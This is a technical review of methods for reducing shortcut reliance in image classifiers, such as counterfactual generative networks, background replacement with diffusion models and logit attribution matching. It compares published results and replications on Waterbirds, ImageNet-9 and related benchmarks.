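To test whether an ImageNet classifier goes by shape or texture, Sauer and Geiger used cue-conflict images, which combine the outline of one class with the texture of another. The *shape bias* is the share of decisions that follow the outline. It was 21.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 54.8% for the shape head, 16.7% for the texture head and 22.9% for the background head. Top-1 accuracy, the share of ordinary ImageNet photographs the classifier gets right on its first guess, fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

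The 54.8% shape bias is for the shape head alone, while the 74.0% accuracy is for the average of all three heads. Sauer and Geiger do not report the shape bias of the average or the accuracy of the shape head on ordinary photographs, so the results do not show that one classifier can gain 33 points of shape bias while losing two points of accuracy. Training on ImageNet together with a stylised version, which repaints the photographs in the style of paintings, gave a single classifier with a shape bias of 34.7% and an accuracy of 74.6%.

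They also measured the background gap on ImageNet-9, which is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand:

| Training | Original images | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and stylised ImageNet | 94.7% | 85.9% | 78.5% | 7.4 |
| ImageNet and recombined images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| Mixed-Rand only | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |

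Training on the recombined images cut the gap by four points, but accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points. The other 2.8 points came from lower accuracy on backgrounds that match the class. Some loss is expected when a classifier stops using a helpful clue, but the network trained on recombined images would have the higher average accuracy only if more than 70% of the test images had random backgrounds. The 1.2-point gain is also small, about 50 images in a test set of roughly 4,000.

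The gap is misleading on its own. The network trained only on Mixed-Rand (last row) has almost no gap, yet it is 7.6 points less accurate on random backgrounds than the ordinary ImageNet network.

Sauer and Geiger attribute part of the remaining gap to differences between generated and real images. If they measured the average of the three heads, some gap was also unavoidable, because one head predicts the class from the background alone.

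### Two replications

Two teams at the University of Amsterdam published replications in the journal *ReScience C* in 2022. One was Bagad and colleagues, and the other was Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*. Neither team had the resources to train classifiers on the full ImageNet, so both used ImageNet-mini, which has the same 1,000 classes but only about 35,000 training images. Bagad and colleagues ran most experiments only once and call their results indicative.

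**The CGN generates good counterfactual images.** Using Sauer and Geiger's released generator weights, Bagad and colleagues produced images similar in quality to the published ones. The shape, texture and background were easy to recognise in the ImageNet images, which were nonetheless highly unrealistic. When the team trained the digit generator from scratch, the masks of some digits collapsed into a black disc with a white border, and classifiers did worse the more digits had collapsed. Adding a loss on mask pixels near the image border made training more reliable and gave an average test accuracy of 89.8% on coloured MNIST.

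The inception scores in Bagad and colleagues' ablation followed the same pattern as in the original. But without the texture loss, the average mask value was 0.4 instead of 0.9, so the mask did not collapse. The team inspected the generated textures and found that they still contained background. This supports the original claim that every loss is necessary, but it also shows that inception score and average mask value can miss a failure to separate the parts.

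Sauer and Geiger report that the ImageNet version of the generator trains in 12 hours on one graphics card. With the default settings in the released code, both teams estimated that training would take well over 150 hours. Bagad and colleagues found another settings file that reduced this to about 20 hours.

**Recombined images make classifiers robust.** On digits, the result depended heavily on the generator. Sauer and Geiger describe training on real and recombined images together, but their code used only recombined ones, so both teams tried both:

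| Generator and training images | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauer and Geiger, published result | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Bagad and colleagues, released generator, real and recombined | 95.9% | 85.5% | 62.8% |
| Bagad and colleagues, released generator, recombined only | 92.3% | 86.5% | 81.4% |
| Ankit and colleagues, released generator, real and recombined | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
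| Ankit and colleagues, released generator, recombined only | 92.7% | 90.4% | 85.1% |
| Ankit and colleagues, retrained generator, real and recombined | 69.0% | 88.5% | 72.9% |
| Ankit and colleagues, retrained generator, recombined only | 43.9% | 87.9% | 75.3% |

Replications with the released generator reproduce most of the published accuracies. When Ankit and colleagues retrained the generator with the provided settings, accuracy on coloured MNIST was 28 points lower, even with real images in the training set. Adding real images to Wildlife MNIST lowered accuracy by 19 points in one replication and raised it by three in the other. A loss is plausible because real images bring the shortcut back into the training set, but the disagreement between replications suggests that unreported training details matter at least as much.

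On ImageNet-mini, Bagad and colleagues measured a shape bias of 49.1% for the shape head, 20.5% for the texture head and 25.7% for the background head, the same ranking as in the original paper. The background gap was 4.9 points, but accuracy on random backgrounds was 68.3%, more than ten points below the ordinary ImageNet network. They did not train an ordinary network on ImageNet-mini for comparison, so the smaller gap could be a side effect of lower accuracy.

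They also tested their three-head classifier on datasets that Sauer and Geiger had not used. It was less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on all of them, scoring 1.4% against 3.4% on deceptive natural photographs, 11.8% against 24.1% on sketches and 17.2% against 19.2% on stylised images. It was also 19 points less accurate on ImageNet-mini itself, so the small training set may explain much of the gap. The proportional drop in accuracy was smallest on the stylised images, where texture is misleading, which fits a classifier that relies more on shape.

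Ankit and colleagues found no gain in shape bias (47.0% for the shape head and 48.1% for the ordinary network), and their three-head classifier had more than 90% accuracy in training but only 11.4% in testing. These figures are weak evidence either way, because something in the evaluation was probably wrong. Even the ordinary network scored 6.4% on Mixed-Same and 7.7% on Mixed-Rand, below the 11% expected from guessing.

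### One object and a known causal structure

The CGN assumes that an image has one main object in front of a background. Sauer and Geiger expect this assumption to fail for scenes with several objects and for medical images, which often have no clear foreground. Small objects are also a problem. For a bird high in the sky, the texture patches are mostly sky, so the texture map is too.

Recombined images are also less realistic than BigGAN's, judging by their inception score of 130.2 against 202.9. The combining rule pastes a surface onto a background and cannot add the object's shadow or match the light. Sauer and Geiger suggest adding a small refinement network after the combining step. They note that their images can change what a classifier relies on but are not good enough to improve its ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

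The method also assumes the causal structure is known, including which part determines the class. In an appendix, Sauer and Geiger relax this last assumption on double-coloured MNIST. They trained one classifier for each mechanism and tested all three on data where the colours agreed with the class in 90%, 95% or 100% of images. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the digit-colour classifier's rose from 59% to 65% and the background-colour classifier's from 82% to 90%. Only shape has a stable relation to the class, so it must be the cause. Choosing the most accurate classifier would have picked the background colour in two of the three settings. This check needs data with several known levels of correlation, and someone still has to choose the three parts.

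### Later generators with separable parts

Reddy and colleagues (2022) argue that a fixed set of three mechanisms does not suit data with other or unknown factors, and that training a generator for each mechanism takes a lot of computation. Their alternative, CONIC, is a single conditional CycleGAN that can change any labelled attribute of an existing image. Extra losses train it to distinguish the attributes it should change from those it should keep. The penalty on internal features mentioned earlier then uses the edited images. *SKDCGN* (2022) keeps the three mechanisms but aims to transfer them to smaller generators that need less computation.

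More recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Several methods separate the object from its background to create training images for classifiers. *Decoupled Data Augmentation for Improving Image Classification* (2024) separates the part of the image that determines the class, alters it cautiously and varies the rest aggressively. *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets* (2026) has a language model describe new backgrounds and a diffusion model fuse them with the object, and it adjusts the strength of the changes to how well the classifier has learned each image. Both aim to improve accuracy in general, and neither splits the object into shape and texture.

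*Evaluating Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Texturing Synthetic Data* (2024) uses an approach closer to the CGN's. It takes shapes from renderings of 3D scenes and textures from a diffusion model, and compares these textures with random ones. *Low-Biased General Annotated Dataset Generation* (2024) trains classifiers on generated images designed to contain little bias, and reports background gaps of 6.4 points for a ResNet-50 and 6.1 for another type of network. Both gaps are wider than the CGN's 3.3 points, although the CGN's classifier also trained on real photographs.

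Other generators serve different purposes. *ObjectCompose* (2024) changes the background around a fixed object to test existing classifiers. *CoInD* (2025) aims to generate requested combinations of attributes. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) aims to remove the link between a class label and correlated attributes from the generated images.

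Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data*, tested whether images from the CoInD generator make a classifier more robust. Their factors were hair colour and gender in CelebA, not shape, texture and background. They removed all blond women from the training set. An ordinary diffusion model trained on this set learned that blond hair goes with male features, and it often added beards when asked for blond women. Only 41% of its images had the requested attributes.

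CoInD addresses this with a penalty on the generator. A diffusion model estimates the *score*, the direction in which a small change makes an image more probable. If hair colour $c_1$ and gender $c_2$ are independent given the image, the scores must satisfy

$$\nabla \log p(x \mid c_1, c_2) = \nabla \log p(x \mid c_1) + \nabla \log p(x \mid c_2) - \nabla \log p(x)$$

CoInD adds the squared difference between the two sides to the generator's training loss, with a weight of 100. This raised the share of images with the requested attributes to 85%. A diffusion model trained on all four combinations reached 97%.

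Gaudi and colleagues then generated 20,000 images, split evenly across the four combinations, and trained a classifier for blond hair on these alone. Its worst-group accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 55.8% for a classifier trained on images from the ordinary diffusion model. Overall accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.1%. As with the CGN, the classifier's loss has no pair penalty, and the robustness comes from training data in which the two attributes are independent.

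The comparison with methods trained on real photographs is less certain, because Gaudi and colleagues took those scores from another paper. Of these methods, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 4.0%, Group DRO 71.7% and the best method 73.3%. They claim a nine-point lead over these baselines, which is their lead over Group DRO, but they lead the best method by only 7.4 points.

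## Replacing backgrounds directly, without learned shape and texture generators

Sauer and Geiger's generator has to learn to separate an object from its background before it can recombine the two. This may be unnecessary if only the background needs to change. If somebody has already outlined the object, replacing the background takes only cutting and pasting, and general-purpose models can now do much of the outlining and repainting.

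### Filling in the object or the background

*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* starts from photographs in which people have marked the object with an outline or a box. The researchers either fill in the background and keep the label, or fill in the area where the object was and change the label to, for example, "not a cat".

The ordinary loss needs a correct class, and the label "not a cat" doesn't give one. The researchers instead use $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the original class. If the classifier still gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 when only the sofa is left, the loss is 2.30, and at 0.1 it is 0.11. They add this loss to the ordinary losses on the originals and on the images with new backgrounds. No term compares an image with its copy, so the method is a form of plain augmentation.

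With only two classes, "not a waterbird" means "landbird", so the loss trains the classifier to label an empty stretch of water a landbird. This can make the classifier use the shortcut backwards. In the two-feature model, if every image gets a copy with the core feature set to zero, the same shortcut and the opposite label, the weights become (0.625, −0.25). Accuracy is then 72.2% when the shortcut is intact and 91.5% when it is reversed. With nine classes the loss is milder, since it rules out only one of them.

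The researchers tried several ways of filling a region:

- **Grey** paints it a uniform mid-grey.
- **Random** uses smooth random colours with noise on each pixel.
- **Shuffle** scatters the region's own pixels, which keeps its colours but destroys every shape.
- **Tile** covers the missing object with copies of the largest rectangle of background that does not touch it.
- **Inpainting** uses CAGAN, a generative network pretrained on ImageNet, to continue the surroundings into the gap.

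They also tried replacing backgrounds with tiles from photographs of other classes, and changing the background pixels with an adversarial attack to raise the classifier's loss.

| Edit | ImageNet-9, background of another class | Waterbirds, backgrounds reversed | Camera traps, new locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 76.1 | 70.2 |
| Object removed, tiled | 45.9 | 81.6 | 70.4 |
| Object removed, shuffled | 48.4 | 71.7 | 68.9 |
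| Object removed, inpainted | 50.0 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| Background shuffled | 53.3 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
| Background random | 53.0 | 80.7 | 70.9 |
| Background attacked | 47.9 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| One edit of each kind | 54.2 | 89.6 | 72.3 |

The figures are averages over three runs. The first two columns give accuracy in percent. The camera-trap column instead gives the area under the ROC curve (out of 100) because some animals are much more common than others. The edits in the last row differ between the three datasets.

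Shuffling the background had the largest effect of any single edit on ImageNet-9, and it also raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 82.0% to 83.5%. The researchers measured reliance on the background by replacing it with one from the next class in the list and recording how much the probability of that class rose. The rise was 10.1 points after training without edits, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with inpainted objects. Much of the gain from shuffling therefore probably came from seeing more images of each object rather than from relying less on the background.

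Tiling did worse than no edit on ImageNet-9. On Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 58.8%, although it stayed at 81.9% on unaltered photographs. The backgrounds in Mixed-Same are also tiled, so the network had probably learned that a tiled pattern means "not this class". The gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand narrowed from 19.5 to 12.3 points, which is another case where a worse classifier has a smaller background gap.

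On Waterbirds, replacing the bird with noise or shuffled pixels also did worse than no edit. A patch of noise marks the image as edited, so the network may learn to classify such images separately without changing how it treats real backgrounds. But grey patches should have the same problem, and they reached 81.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points between runs.

The Waterbirds column gives accuracy over all 2,897 test images with reversed backgrounds, not worst-group accuracy. Of these images, 2,255 show landbirds, so a score of 89.6% could come from 97% on landbirds over water and only 64% on waterbirds over land.

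The camera-trap photographs come from the study by Beery and colleagues, and the test images in the table are from places the network had not seen in training. No single edit gained more than 1.7 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs. A penalty on the classifier's sensitivity to pixels outside the animal's box did slightly better than any single edit (72.2) without changing any image, and combining this penalty with tiling gave the best result, 74.0. The animals' boxes are often small, and the researchers did not adapt the inpainting network to these photographs.

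### Finding the object with the classifier itself

Outlining objects by hand takes a lot of work. In *Decompose-and-Compose*, Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead get a rough outline from a classifier trained with ERM. An attribution method scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. They hide the 20% of pixels with the lowest scores, then 40%, 60% and 80%, and record the loss each time. The loss changes little while only unimportant pixels are hidden, then rises steeply once important ones are hidden too. They use the bend in this curve to decide how much to hide.

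The mask leaves visible whatever the network relied on, which may not be the object. On Waterbirds, the ERM network attended more to the bird than to the background. On Dominoes, where each image joins a photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1 that agrees with the label 90% of the time, it attended more to the digit. Noohdani and colleagues therefore train once with the normal mask and once with the inverted one, and keep the version with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation data. The normal mask gave 88.4% and the inverted one 22.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 19.6% and 89.2% on Dominoes. Choosing between them requires validation images in which the shortcut fails.

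They then combine an image $x_i$ with an image $x_j$ from another class:

$$\hat x = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)(1-m_j)\,x_j + (1-m_i)\,m_j\,b$$

Here $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the two masks, equal to 1 on the object. The first term keeps the object from $x_i$, and the second adds the background of $x_j$ around it. The third uses $b$, the average colour of the batch, to fill any hole left by the object in $x_j$. The composite gets the label of $x_i$.

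The method combines the images with the lowest loss. Their masks are more reliable, and most of them come from the common groups, so exchanging backgrounds between classes produces the rare combinations, such as a waterbird on land. Training on the originals and composites then updates only the network's last layer.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 92.3% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 89.2% on Dominoes, and from 61.3% to 78.3% on MetaShift, a dataset of cat and dog images whose furniture and outdoor objects differ between training and test. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a simpler method, retrains the last layer on real validation images balanced across groups. It scored 92.3% on Waterbirds, 90.0% on Dominoes and 72.8% on MetaShift, so the composites had a clear advantage only on MetaShift.

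On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 81.9%, but locating the hair seems to have contributed little, since the normal and inverted masks gave almost the same validation accuracy (84.6% and 83.9%). For this dataset, Noohdani and colleagues also balanced the two hair colours during retraining, which may account for much of the gain.

### Redrawing the object

Parast (2025), in *DDB Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations*, keeps the scene and changes the bird. Given a text prompt, a segmentation model outlines a landbird, and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion repaints that region as a waterbird. The result is a waterbird on land. Because its label has changed, it cannot be used in a pair penalty, and the same is true of an image with the object removed.

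Many of these edits fail. Parast generated 2,412 images for Waterbirds and discarded 924 because the ERM classifier's prediction had not changed as it should, or had changed for the wrong reason. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% with this filter and 91.3% without it. The diffusion model also has to learn what each class looks like from 20 to 40 images, preferably from the rare groups. Without this step, accuracy was 88.9%.

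### Generated backgrounds in matched pairs

The methods so far use edited images as separate examples. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) argue in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* that this lets the network keep using the background, and they add an objective that matches differently edited versions of the same photograph.

To produce the images, Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts text, first uses the object's class name to draw a box around it. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) then uses the box to outline the object, and FLUX.1-Fill, a diffusion model, repaints everything outside the outline from a text prompt. Finally, the researchers paste the original object back with slightly blurred edges, so its pixels are nearly unchanged.

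Each photograph gets four generated versions, one per fixed prompt. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest, so each bird appears twice against water and twice against land. Among the generated images alone, the background therefore no longer predicts the kind of bird.

The matching objective is *contrastive*. It trains the network to recognise which two images in a batch show the same object. The encoder (the network without its final layer) and a small extra network turn each image into a list of 128 numbers. Write $z$ for one image's list, $z^+$ for that of another version of the same photograph, and $s$ for the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The loss for $z$ is

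$$-\ln\frac{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'\neq z} e^{s(z,z')/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, including the partner, and $\tau = 0.2$.

Suppose a batch has two versions of each of three birds, so each image has five others to compare with. If an image's similarity is 0.9 with its partner and 0.5 with the other four, its loss is 0.43. If the encoder responds to the scene, the similarity may be only 0.5 with the partner and 0.9 with a different bird over the same ocean. With the other three still at 0.5, the loss is 2.43. An encoder that gives every image the same output has a loss of $\ln 5 = 1.61$, so this objective, unlike a pair penalty on its own, does not favour a constant output.

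It also differs from a pair penalty in using no class labels. The objective treats two photographs of different albatrosses as different objects and pushes their representations apart, even though the classifier should give both the same answer. Because this training happens before classification training, there is no penalty weight to balance against the classification loss. Yadav and colleagues train the encoder this way for ten epochs, then replace the small extra network with a classification layer and train for six more epochs on the class labels. The first two of these six epochs give every group equal weight, and the last four use Group DRO. Lower learning rates for the early layers protect what the encoder has learned.

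### Scores and the ablation

Besides Waterbirds, Yadav and colleagues used MetaShift and a set of fox and wolf photographs from NICO++. In MetaShift, the training photographs show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while all the test photographs show cats or dogs with shelves. The NICO++ test photographs show autumn scenes or dim light, both of which the researchers deliberately left out of their prompts.

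| Method | Group labels for | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | nothing | 70.8% (0.5) | 61.3% (3.4) | 74.9% (1.8) |
| Group DRO | training, validation | 91.6% (1.3) | 67.1% (3.5) | 76.1% (1.5) |
| DFR | validation | 92.3% (0.4) | 72.8% (0.6) | 87.3% (3.9) |
| Noohdani and colleagues | validation | 92.4% (0.4) | 78.3% (1.6) | 84.9% (3.2) |
| Yadav and colleagues | training, validation | 92.5% (0.3) | 81.7% (2.2) | 87.4% (3.8) |

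The table gives the worst-group accuracy that Yadav and colleagues report over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets. Their method, cross-variant learning, is 0.1 points ahead on Waterbirds and NICO++, which is too small to count as a lead given the variation between runs. On MetaShift it is 3.4 points ahead. They report 88.4% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on MetaShift for Parast's method, but Parast reports 93.0% and 81.2%. With Parast's figures, cross-variant learning would be second on Waterbirds and half a point ahead on MetaShift.

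The most useful experiment removes parts of the method one at a time on Waterbirds. Without the contrastive stage, which matches the variants, the network uses the same generated images only as extra training examples with Group DRO, and worst-group accuracy falls from 92.5% to 89.6%.

Two things weaken the comparison. The contrastive arm gets ten more epochs of training on bird photographs. There is also no run with ordinary contrastive learning, which would match two crops of the same image with the same background. The gain could therefore come from contrastive training in general and not from the changed backgrounds. Other choices in the procedure had larger effects. Removing the two balanced epochs lowered performance by 4.8 points, and removing the lower learning rates for early layers lowered it by 6.7.

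The 89.6% is also lower than the 91.6% listed for Group DRO without any generated images. Incorrect group labels may be the reason. According to the paper's text, each generated image takes the background label of its prompt. However, its table of image counts lists 280 waterbirds on land after generation, exactly five times the original 56. Labeling by prompt would give 2,204, because each of the 1,074 waterbirds gets two land versions. If training instead gave each generated image the background label of its original, as the table implies, 40% of the images in every group would show the wrong background, and the group labels would be of little use to Group DRO. The contrastive stage does not use these labels, so it would be unaffected.

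### Exact swaps and generated ones

Detecting the object again is also the only automatic check on the generated images. It removed none of them on Waterbirds, unsurprisingly, since the researchers had just pasted the original bird back in. The check does not show whether the background changed. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) measured background changes for a different pipeline, based on Stable Diffusion. The edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits replaced the true background with the opposite type. FLUX.1-Fill may well replace backgrounds more reliably.

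Alavi also compared generated backgrounds with exact swaps, which cut the bird out along its known outline and paste it onto a real photograph of another scene. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.1% for ERM, 80.0% with generated backgrounds and 94.0% with exact swaps. DFR reached 92.2% in the same experiments. The swaps had an unusual advantage because Waterbirds images are made the same way. Ordinary photographs don't come with perfect outlines, and the scenes in the test set aren't known in advance.

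Both arms trained on the edited images with a pair penalty, a KL divergence between the predictions for the image and its edit. Alavi tested this penalty with some bad edits, on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. In 10% of the edits, a bird of the other class replaced the original bird while the label stayed the same. Worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it. Training on wrongly labelled birds does some harm, and the penalty adds to it by pushing the model to make the same prediction for birds of different classes.

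### What each method needs

None of these methods requires a generator trained to separate shape, texture and background, but each needs some other way to find the object or the shortcut:

| Method | Finds the object with | Labels for the shortcut | Image generator | Part that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling by mask | outlines or boxes drawn by people | none | none, or an inpainting network | background or whole object |
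| Noohdani and colleagues | attribution scores of an ERM network | validation images | none | background |
| Parast | text-prompted segmentation | validation images | Stable Diffusion | object |
| Yadav and colleagues | Grounding DINO and SAM | training and validation images | FLUX.1-Fill | background |

Text-prompted segmentation could also replace the human outlines in the first row. It works best for common objects that a detector can find by name. On the fox and wolf photographs, the detector sometimes missed the animal in the original or edited version, leaving 8,326 of a possible 10,030 images.

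### Shortcuts that a new background leaves alone

Replacing the background leaves the object's texture unchanged, along with its colour, size and usually its position in the frame. A pair penalty does not discourage a classifier from recognising leopards by their spots alone, because every edited copy still has the spots. The contrastive objective may even encourage this, since a distinctive surface makes it easy to recognise the same animal in a new scene. Sauer and Geiger's separate texture mechanism is more useful against this shortcut.

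Noohdani and colleagues distinguish shortcuts in other parts of the image from shortcuts that are attributes of the object itself, and their method addresses only the first kind. Their example of the second kind is hair in CelebA. By their counts, 8.2% of people without blond hair are bald or wear a hat, compared with 0.6% of blond people, and blond hair is also more often wavy. These clues remain when the hair is moved to another face.

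*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* suggests treating colour the same way as backgrounds, by giving the object random colours and keeping its label. However, someone must first suspect that the classifier relies on colour, whereas a mask around the object is useful against any background, familiar or not.

Replacing backgrounds can also leave shortcuts elsewhere in the image. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, 2023) found that reducing reliance on one shortcut often increases reliance on others, including when the method is background augmentation. In Alavi's version of Waterbirds with watermarks, replacing only the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. But accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, as it did in the two-feature model when a second shortcut was left unedited. Swapping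 backgrounds and toggling watermarks together raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%, so each known shortcut needed its own kind of edit.

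## Logit attribution matching and other tests that change only the loss

Most of the comparisons so far changed the edited images and the loss together. CAMEL's ablations lack a run without the penalty, and the copies in CoRe's image-quality task could hardly have helped the pooled network. Most of the experiments below compare runs that use the same edited images and differ mainly in the loss. (Bai and colleagues make a similar comparison on frozen features.) The best penalty varies between experiments, and some penalties do worse than plain augmentation.

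### What an edit preserves

A consistency penalty on all the logits assumes that both images in a pair contain the same evidence for every class. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) points out that many edits preserve the evidence for only one class. If a photograph shows a cow in a pasture with a bird behind it, pasting the cow onto a beach also deletes the bird. The label "cow" still holds, but the score for "bird" should fall, and a penalty on all the logits discourages this drop.

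The paper proposes *logit attribution matching* (LAM), which compares only the evidence for the labelled class and splits it up by feature. The last layer of a network computes the logit of class $y$ as a weighted sum of $m$ features,

$$z_y(x) = \sum_{u=1}^{m} w_{uy}\, f_u(x)$$

and each term $w_{uy} f_u(x)$ is the contribution of feature $u$. For a pair with label $y$, the penalty is

$$d_{\text{LAM}}(x, x') = \sum_{u=1}^{m} \big(w_{uy} f_u(x) - w_{uy} f_u(x')\big)^2 = \sum_{u=1}^{m} w_{uy}^2 \big(f_u(x) - f_u(x')\big)^2$$

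Suppose that a small network has four features and that the edit moves the cow from the pasture to the beach:

| Feature responds to | Value in original | Value in copy | Weight for "cow" | Contribution in original | Contribution in copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's outline | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Grass | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Sand | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Bird | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cow logit is 6 for both images, so a penalty on that logit alone is zero. But half of the logit comes from the scenery, so a cow in snow would get a logit of only 3. Plain augmentation could produce such weights, because grass and sand both appear with the label "cow". The LAM penalty is $9 + 9 = 18$, which pushes down the weights on grass and sand.

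Suppose the bird feature also has a weight of 2 for the class "bird", and the other features have a weight of 0 for it. The bird logit then falls from 4 to 0. Matching all the logits gives a penalty of 16, which comes entirely from the bird. Matching the four features gives $9 + 9 + 4 = 22$, so it penalizes the change in the bird as well as the changes in the scenery. Another weakness of feature matching is that halving every feature and doubling every weight cuts its penalty to 5.5 without changing the predictions, whereas LAM's penalty stays at 18.

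LAM ignores the weights for classes other than the pair's label. A negative weight from grass to "camel" would help the network recognise cows in pastures by lowering the camel logit, but only camel pairs in which the amount of grass changes can penalise that weight. LAM therefore needs edits that vary the shortcut within every class.

The paper also proves that a classifier minimises the loss on any test distribution whose core features all occur in training, provided it minimises the loss on the training distribution and gives the same prediction to any two images with the same core features. This theorem justifies pair penalties in general, but only for pairs with full coverage.

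### Plain augmentation against seven penalties

The researchers tested LAM on five datasets and trained every arm three times. They made *targeted* edits, designed to change a likely shortcut:

- **ImageNet-9:** a black background for about 5% of the training images. The test images have random backgrounds.
- **NICO** (animals and vehicles in various settings): another background for about 5% of the images. The test shows each class in a new setting.
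- **PACS** (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches): Stable Diffusion redraws photographs as outlines, for about 10% of the images. The test uses a style missing from training.
- **iWildCam** (camera traps): each animal pasted onto an empty scene from a place where its species occurs. The test photographs come from new places.
- **Camelyon** (tissue slides, tumour or not): altered stain colours. The slides in the test come from another hospital.

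| Training | ImageNet-9 | NICO | PACS | iWildCam | Camelyon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without edits | 83.3 | 95.3 | 82.8 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Plain augmentation | 86.0 | 95.9 | 84.5 | 36.5 | 90.5 | 78.7 |
| Probabilities, KL | 86.9 | 95.4 | 85.0 | 40.3 | 92.8 | 80.1 |
| Probabilities, Jensen–Shannon | 86.0 | 95.0 | 84.3 | 37.1 | 94.8 | 79.4 |
| All logits | 86.8 | 95.3 | 83.1 | 34.3 | 93.4 | 78.6 |
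| Features | 87.6 | 95.5 | 81.7 | 36.0 | 94.3 | 79.0 |
| Probability of the labelled class | 86.7 | 95.8 | 84.8 | 38.4 | 91.7 | 79.5 |
| Logit of the labelled class | 86.2 | 95.9 | 85.3 | 38.5 | 93.9 | 80.0 |
| LAM | 88.1 | 96.5 | 86.0 | 41.2 | 93.5 | 81.1 |

The labels of the last seven rows show what the penalty compares. The figures are accuracies in percent, except on iWildCam, where the score is macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

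Most of the improvement came from the edits, which raised the average by 7.3 points when used as plain augmentation. LAM added another 2.4 points and was the only penalty that beat plain augmentation on all five datasets. Its lead was 4.7 points on iWildCam, more than ten times the standard deviation of either arm, but only 0.6 points on NICO, where the standard deviations were 0.3.

The older penalties did much worse when the copies came from RandAugment, which applies random rotations, crops and colour changes without targeting any shortcut. With these copies, plain augmentation averaged 76.6. Three of the four older penalties scored lower, with 75.4 for matching the features, 76.2 for matching all the logits and 76.3 for the Jensen–Shannon penalty. The KL penalty scored 77.2 and LAM scored 78.2.

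To test the explanation about deleted objects, the researchers pasted a small second animal into the background of every iWildCam photograph that showed an animal. On this version, LAM scored 29.8 and plain augmentation with targeted edits scored 28.2. The four older penalties, which compare all classes or all features, scored between 23.9 and 26.3. On Camelyon, which has only two classes and no background objects to delete, all four older penalties beat plain augmentation, and the Jensen–Shannon penalty beat LAM.

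### How equal the arms were

The paper does not make clear whether the edited copies also count as labelled examples in the penalty arms. Its formula applies the classification loss to the original distribution and uses the copies only in the penalty, but its summary of the training data lists originals and copies for both the penalty and plain-augmentation arms. The scores suggest that the arms differed in more than the penalty weight $\lambda$. With RandAugment copies of the iWildCam photographs, matching all the logits scored 29.6, below both plain augmentation (33.8) and ERM without any edits (30.2). If the arms differed only in $\lambda$, tuning it should rarely give a score so far below plain augmentation, since a small enough weight would bring back plain augmentation.

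The penalty arms also appear to draw a separate batch of pairs at every training step. On ImageNet-9, a step used 64 training images and 64 pairs during the main phase of training. With copies of 5% of the images, a batch of 64 in the plain arm would contain about three copies. LAM could therefore have done better partly because it used the copies more often. The researchers varied the number of copies, which allows a rough check:

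| Share of ImageNet-9 images with a copy | Plain augmentation | LAM |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.0 | 88.1 |
| 10% | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| 20% | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| 50% | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| 100% | 87.8 | 90.4 |

When every image has a copy, half of the images in the plain augmentation arm are copies, and LAM still leads by 2.6 points, so unequal use of the copies is unlikely to explain the lead. LAM with copies of 5% of the images also did slightly better than plain augmentation with copies of all of them.

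The penalty's lead over the plain arm does not shrink as copies become plentiful, unlike in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment. The type of edit may be the reason. No test image has a black background, so more black backgrounds do little to prepare the plain arm for new scenes, while the penalty requires only that the background differ from the original.

LAM also scored higher than plain augmentation when the object outlines were rough. When the researchers cut out the objects along their bounding boxes, LAM scored 85.9% and plain augmentation 85.2%. With a weak segmentation network the scores were 86.6% and 83.9%, and with the better method used above they were 88.1% and 86.0%.

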